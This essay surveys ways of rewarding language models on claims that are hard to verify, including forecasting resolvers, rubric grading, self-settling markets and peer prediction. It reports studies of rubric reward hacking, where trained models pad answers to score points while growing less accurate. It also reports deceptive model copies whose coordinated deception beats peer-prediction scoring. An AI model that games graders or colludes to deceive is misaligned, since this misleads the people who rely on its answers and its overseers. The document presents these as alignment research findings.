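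This seems to conflict with the work of Moya and colleagues, who rescued a training run by auditing a random quarter of accepted answers. But their model used one trick on every question, so a random sample was bound to reveal it, and they changed the training to discourage it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the wrong answers differed from problem to problem, so correcting one probably taught the model little about the others.

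In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model attempts each problem eight times, and a system based on Lean checks only the most common answer. If the check succeeds, the attempts with that answer receive a reward. If it fails, they receive a small penalty, and the attempts with less common answers receive a mixture of small rewards and penalties that keeps the model learning.

On average across nine tests of mathematics, coding and other skills, the three models scored 35.4%, 31.9% and 43.9%, close to the 35.6%, 31.5% and 43.9% they scored when trained with an answer key. Rewarding the most common answer without a check gave 32.6%, 30.9% and 41.4%.

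The checks relied on a program to translate each problem and answer into Lean, and only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were correct. For a language model used as a judge, the figure was 75.9%, though it rejected fewer correct answers. The checks could still help because they did not simply repeat the model's own opinion.

Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the most common answer even when its check failed, and the three scores fell to 28.3%, 30.6% and 34.2%. By their formula, this is the same as never checking, because the most common answer is rewarded whether or not the check succeeds. Yet the scores for this version and for never checking differ by more than seven points on the largest model. Either the runs varied a great deal or the set-ups differed in some other way, so the near-perfect match with the answer key may be partly luck.

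Other results suggest that an outside check can be useful without being very accurate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 25% to 39% of the answers a tool approved were correct. Using the tool's output to give some votes more weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer it rejected made the results worse.

Checks can also show how often the main resolver errs. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model to estimate how many correct answers the checker is rejecting. Training can then allow for those errors. When the checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. But a similar correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when the researchers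 supplied the true error rate, an average that does not show which answers are wrong.

The share of checks needed depends on the scheme. Egashira and colleagues needed a check at every second step to prevent the worst collapses. A designer can use far fewer if the unchecked rewards are mostly right, or can drop the questions where those rewards are unreliable.

For forecasting, checking would often take a manageable amount of time. The expert who worked with Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes per question. At that rate, checking a fifth of the 5,120 questions that Turtel and colleagues used would take about 220 hours. FutureWorld adds 500 questions a day, so checking a fifth of them would take nearly 22 hours a day, or roughly three people working full time.

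## Claims that no outcome settles

An expert can check a resolver's verdict on a rate cut in a few minutes because the central bank publishes its decisions. But no one can check whether unemployment would be lower today if the bank had cut its rate a year earlier. Outcome-based rewards need a recorded result, and many claims will not have one in time for a training run, or ever.

The table sorts claims by what it would take to resolve them. The question about Dallas comes from FutureWorld, the live training system built by Han and colleagues, and the other examples are invented.

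| Claim | What would settle it | What an outcome-based scheme can do |
|---|---|---|
| The highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F | A weather record, within a day | Reward the forecast directly |
| The country's public debt will exceed 150% of its GDP in 2060 | A public record, decades from now | Leave it out, or ask about next year's debt |
| Unemployment would be lower now if the bank had cut its rate a year ago | No record, because the bank did not cut | Leave it out, use the effects of past cuts as a stand-in, or ask a judge |
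| The bank ought to accept higher inflation to save jobs | An argument about what matters | Leave it out, poll economists, or ask a judge |

Someone will eventually be able to look up the debt in 2060, but a training run can't wait that long. Long-range forecasts made in the 1990s would be of little use for practice, because a language model's training data already includes what happened next. Asking about next year's debt is practical, but a model could learn to answer well from budget news without learning much about how an ageing population affects debt.

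A stand-in can also mislead when its outcome is clear. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of markets on a death rate with and without a health programme. The forecast death rate might be higher with the programme even if the programme saves lives, because governments may adopt it only when many people are already dying. A resolver could settle both markets correctly, and the forecasts would still mislead anyone deciding whether to adopt the programme.

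A poll of economists would give the moral claim a measurable stand-in, but it would train a model to predict what economists think. If the designer asks a judge instead, the scheme is judge-based for that claim, and the objection applies in full. In the tests on appeal cases, every model judge favoured the more skilful advocate.

### How leaving claims out shapes training

FutureWorld (April 2026) uses only questions about events whose outcomes should be available the next evening. Over five days, it still found no answer to an average of 35.65% of its questions. Some websites published results late, and organisers postponed or cancelled some events. The system discards these questions, so if it starts with 500, the model learns from about 320.

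Discarding questions can bias the ones that remain. Suppose a model forecasts whether each of 100 committees will approve a proposal tomorrow. Fifty approve, 20 reject and 30 postpone the vote, so the chance of approval was 50%. But if the pipeline drops the postponed votes because it finds no result, 50 of the remaining 70 are approvals, and the forecast that earns the most reward is 71%. The model learns to overestimate the chance of approval even though the resolver made no mistake about any vote.

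Han and colleagues acknowledge that they may be wasting questions whose answers would appear a few days later. Waiting longer would recover some of these questions, but would not help with a claim that has no answer to retrieve.

Chandak and colleagues discarded an even larger share. Their pipeline generated about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and kept 52,183, or 7%. A language model rejected 60% of the original questions, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. Later cuts had other purposes, such as keeping only one question per article and removing numerical answers. The remaining answers are usually names or places, one to three words long.

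FutureWorld has a filter meant to keep only meaningful questions, but the events must also settle quickly. Examples from its accompanying benchmark include the price of pigs in yuan and the words Google will use on its next earnings call. A model can practice a great deal on such questions without ever having to forecast the effects of a law over ten years.

An answer to a resolvable question can also contain claims that nobody scores. Suppose a model writes that the central bank will probably cut its rate because the government has been pressing it to. If the bank cuts, training makes the whole answer more likely, including the explanation, even if the bank actually cut because prices were falling. Wrong explanations often lead to wrong forecasts on other questions, so training will discourage many of them. But if two explanations lead to the same forecasts, the reward cannot favour the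 true one.

### Does training on resolvable claims carry over?

Han and colleagues trained three models on yes-or-no questions and then tested them on multiple-choice and numerical ones. All three improved, so what they learned was not limited to one format. But the answers to these questions were also expected to be found within a day or so.

Chandak and colleagues tested more kinds of transfer in a December 2025 study. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, mostly on short-answer questions about the news, and reported these results.

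| Test | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025 | Accuracy and Brier score | A better Brier score than a model with 120 billion parameters |
| 86 questions from FutureX, an outside forecasting benchmark | Accuracy and Brier score | The highest accuracy of the models compared |
| Yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028 | Whether the forecasts fitted together | Improvements of 44% and 19% on two groups of measures |
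| Three benchmarks of factual and reasoning questions | Whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy | Improvement on all three |

The last result is the best evidence that a general skill carries over from forecasting to other questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The model became better calibrated on science questions and obscure facts, although its training consisted of forecasting. A model that assigns low confidence to its guesses might also be more cautious about claims that nobody can check.

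But the benchmark questions all have answer keys. The questions about 2028 come closer to the hard cases, because Chandak and colleagues checked the forecasts for consistency without waiting for the outcomes. For example, they checked whether the chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100%. Earlier research had found that consistent models also tend to forecast well. But a model that gives a coup a 90% chance and no coup a 10% chance is consistent even if a coup is very unlikely.

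Chandak and colleagues did not test counterfactual or moral claims. They also left out long forecasts, such as an essay on how a war might develop, because it is "unclear how to grade these". They found that training only on short-answer questions did not improve a model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added 2,000 of those to the final training set. If skill does not always carry over between two kinds of forecasting question, a designer should not assume that it carries over to very different questions, such as counterfactual or moral ones.

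A designer could learn more by training a model on questions that settle within a week and testing it on questions that take a year. If the model stayed accurate on the longer questions, that would be some reason to trust its forecasts for the next decade. But no such test can include a claim that never settles, so Collins's objection to calibrating a detector with an artificial pulse applies here too.

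### A better grader with the same rubric

Some developers try to make a judge's task more like a resolver's by giving it a rubric, a list of criteria worth a certain number of points each. A language model then answers a series of small questions, such as whether a medical answer mentions a drug's side effects. The reward is:

reward = points for the criteria that the answer meets / total points

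*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two ways rubric grading can go wrong. The grader can misapply the rubric, or it can correctly apply a rubric that poorly describes a good answer.

They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader or a strong one, and had three leading models from different companies apply the same rubrics for comparison. On the medical questions, all three leading models rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader judged newly satisfied, and this share rose to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A better grader therefore fixed much of the first problem.

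It did not fix the second. The three leading models compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
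| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

This probably happened because about 90% of the rubric points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% were for being correct or for leaving out something harmful. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead someone. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

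Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, since they did not retrain the model with different rubrics. They also ran each version of the training only once. Language models giving their overall opinion judged that the answers had become worse, so this finding depends on the kind of judge that rubrics are meant to improve on.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the loss of answer quality more to adding up points than to the criteria themselves. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 4 points for each of five pieces of background information. An answer with all the background but no mention of an ambulance scores 20 out of 30, while one that only says to call an ambulance scores 10. In a real example from the study, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.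 Grouping the criteria so that they had to be met together, without changing their wording, recovered a third of the lost quality, so changing how points are combined fixed only part of the problem.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to earn points with a fixed template. This may stop a model from relying on a few easy criteria, but it cannot add criteria that the full rubric lacks.

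A flawed rubric can still be useful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment where reversing the criteria cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some of them did only gradual damage. They compare the reversed rubric to a resolver that is worse than chance, and the incomplete one to a resolver that is merely noisy. The usefulness of an incomplete rubric depends largely on whether the model can gain points by making the unlisted qualities worse, as it apparently could when it padded its medical answers.

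### Markets that settle themselves

Another approach is to do without a resolver and reward people or models for how their answers relate to one another. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as the effect of a policy.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give a probability of their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small, fixed probability.
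3. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. The market pays everyone else according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs.

If r is the last forecast, q is the forecaster's own and s is the one just before it, then:

payment = r × ln(q / s) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − s))

Suppose the question is whether an earlier rate cut would have reduced unemployment, and the market stands at 0.5 when a forecaster arrives.

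| The forecaster's probability | Payment if the last forecast is 0.8 | Payment if the last forecast is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | −0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | −0.95 |

A forecaster's best strategy is to report what they expect the last forecast to be on average. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this matches the forecaster's honest belief about the question if enough people with information of their own forecast in between. The last forecaster has then seen much more evidence, so their forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. Someone could try to mislead the last forecaster by exaggerating, but the information from everyone in between would outweigh the exaggeration. People near the end get a flat fee because too few others come after them.

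The proof replaces the resolver with assumptions about the forecasters. They must be fully rational, care only about their average payment and start from the same beliefs. Each must also have information that is at least somewhat useful and, given the true answer, independent of what the others know. Independence is doubtful for the question about unemployment. If all the forecasters learned economics from the same mistaken textbook, the last forecast will contain the textbook's mistake, and the market will reward people for repeating it.

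Other patterns of behaviour besides honesty are also stable. Everyone could repeat the same number, although nobody would then earn anything from the formula. Everyone could also swap Yes and No, which Srinivasan and colleagues consider less plausible than honesty. They left testing the market with real forecasters to future work.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, is sceptical of a simpler version, an ordinary market that settles at its own final price. It calls this a bubble "without a fundamental value", because the price depends only on what traders expect it to be. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long, and its forecasts later proved 75% correct. But the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments, so the result does not show that a market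 works when traders know that no outcome will settle it. The survey treats the design by Srinivasan and colleagues as a form of peer prediction rather than as a market of this kind.

### Predicting one another's answers

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping someone predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to train a language model. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3?

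The answer is 4, but most people say 3. Someone who knows the answer can often predict this mistake, while someone who says 3 rarely expects others to say 4. So if Alice says 4 and correctly predicts that Bob will say 3, while Bob says 3 and wrongly predicts that Alice will too, a listener who can't do the mathematics has a reason to trust Alice. The SAT, an American university entrance test, included the puzzle in 1982 with 3 as its official answer, so a model rewarded for matching the answer key would have learned the wrong answer.

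Rewarding people directly for such predictions has a loophole, since Alice could predict Bob honestly and answer the puzzle at random. The training method therefore uses a third model, called the expert, to make the predictions:

score = ln(chance the expert gives to Bob's answer after reading Alice's) − ln(chance it gave before)

For example, if Alice's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to Bob's answer from 0.1 to 0.4, she scores ln(0.4 / 0.1) = 1.39. If her answer is misleading and lowers the probability to 0.05, she scores ln(0.05 / 0.1) = −0.69.

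Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then had four copies of a model answer questions, with one copy told to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The scores never used the correct answers, but the training recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters but worked better than a judge with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that because a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, it relies more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer lowers the deceiver's score more.

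Peer prediction also needs assumptions in place of a resolver. The basic theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, and honesty is then each participant's best policy as long as the others are honest too. A second theorem relaxes that assumption if the group is large and varied enough, but neither theorem covers participants who cooperate to deceive. In one experiment with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the group was deceptive. A smaller expert did better in a similar test. Another gap, noted in the slides, is that Alice has no reason to mention something only she knows, because saying it will not help anyone predict Bob.

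The method also works best on subjects where answers are easiest to check. The correlation between a model's peer prediction score and its accuracy was 0.66 in science and mathematics and 0.02 in the humanities. For general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues could measure this only because the questions had known answers. They also recommend choosing an expert by trying several models on such questions, so even this method needs some resolved questions to set up.

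Peer prediction probably cannot settle whether a central bank should accept inflation to save jobs. Even if there is a moral truth about this, people's opinions may predict one another because they come from the same upbringing, newspapers and training data, rather than because they are true. If there is no such truth, the method can still find the opinions that best predict other opinions, but it can at most reward people for reporting their views honestly.

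### Is a partial anchor enough?

Defenders of outcome-based rewards can accept all this and still argue that scoring some claims makes a model's other claims more reliable. The improvement in calibration outside forecasting supports them. So do the experiments in which providing true answers to a well-chosen fifth of the mathematics problems gave most of the benefit of providing them all. Without an outside check, training on a model's own most common answers collapsed, and Gupta and Joshi report that techniques meant to stabilise such training only delayed the collapse.

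An argument that no outcome can settle may still contain steps that someone can check. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, accept a mathematical answer if no rival model can point to a specific error that holds up under examination. Model judges decide whether each alleged error is real, and people step in when the judges disagree, but nobody has to understand the whole answer. The same approach could catch a contradiction in a moral argument, or a false claim about how many jobs a rate cut saved. But an answer can survive criticism and still be wrong, and Marro and colleagues warn that subjective questions may not have errors that can be checked this way. Their procedure drops badly posed questions and disputes that people cannot resolve.

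Critics reply that the claims left out are often the ones that matter most. Srinivasan and colleagues had in mind questions that governments need answered, such as what a policy will cause and what the economy will look like in decades. Chandak and colleagues say the most important things to forecast, such as scientific breakthroughs and geopolitical shocks, are often possibilities nobody thought to ask about. The mathematics experiments do not answer this criticism, because the checked problems were of the same kind as the unchecked ones. A few thousand correct verdicts on interest rates might make a model more careful in general, but they contain very little information about whether inflation is worse than unemployment.

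The defenders' case is strongest for claims that rely on the same facts and methods as claims an outcome can settle. For example, a forecast for ten years from now may depend on the same budget figures as a forecast for next year. The case is weakest for moral claims, because a model could be right about every fact and still give bad advice. A model may state both kinds of claim in the same confident tone, so a reader who knows its forecasting record could easily trust it equally on both.
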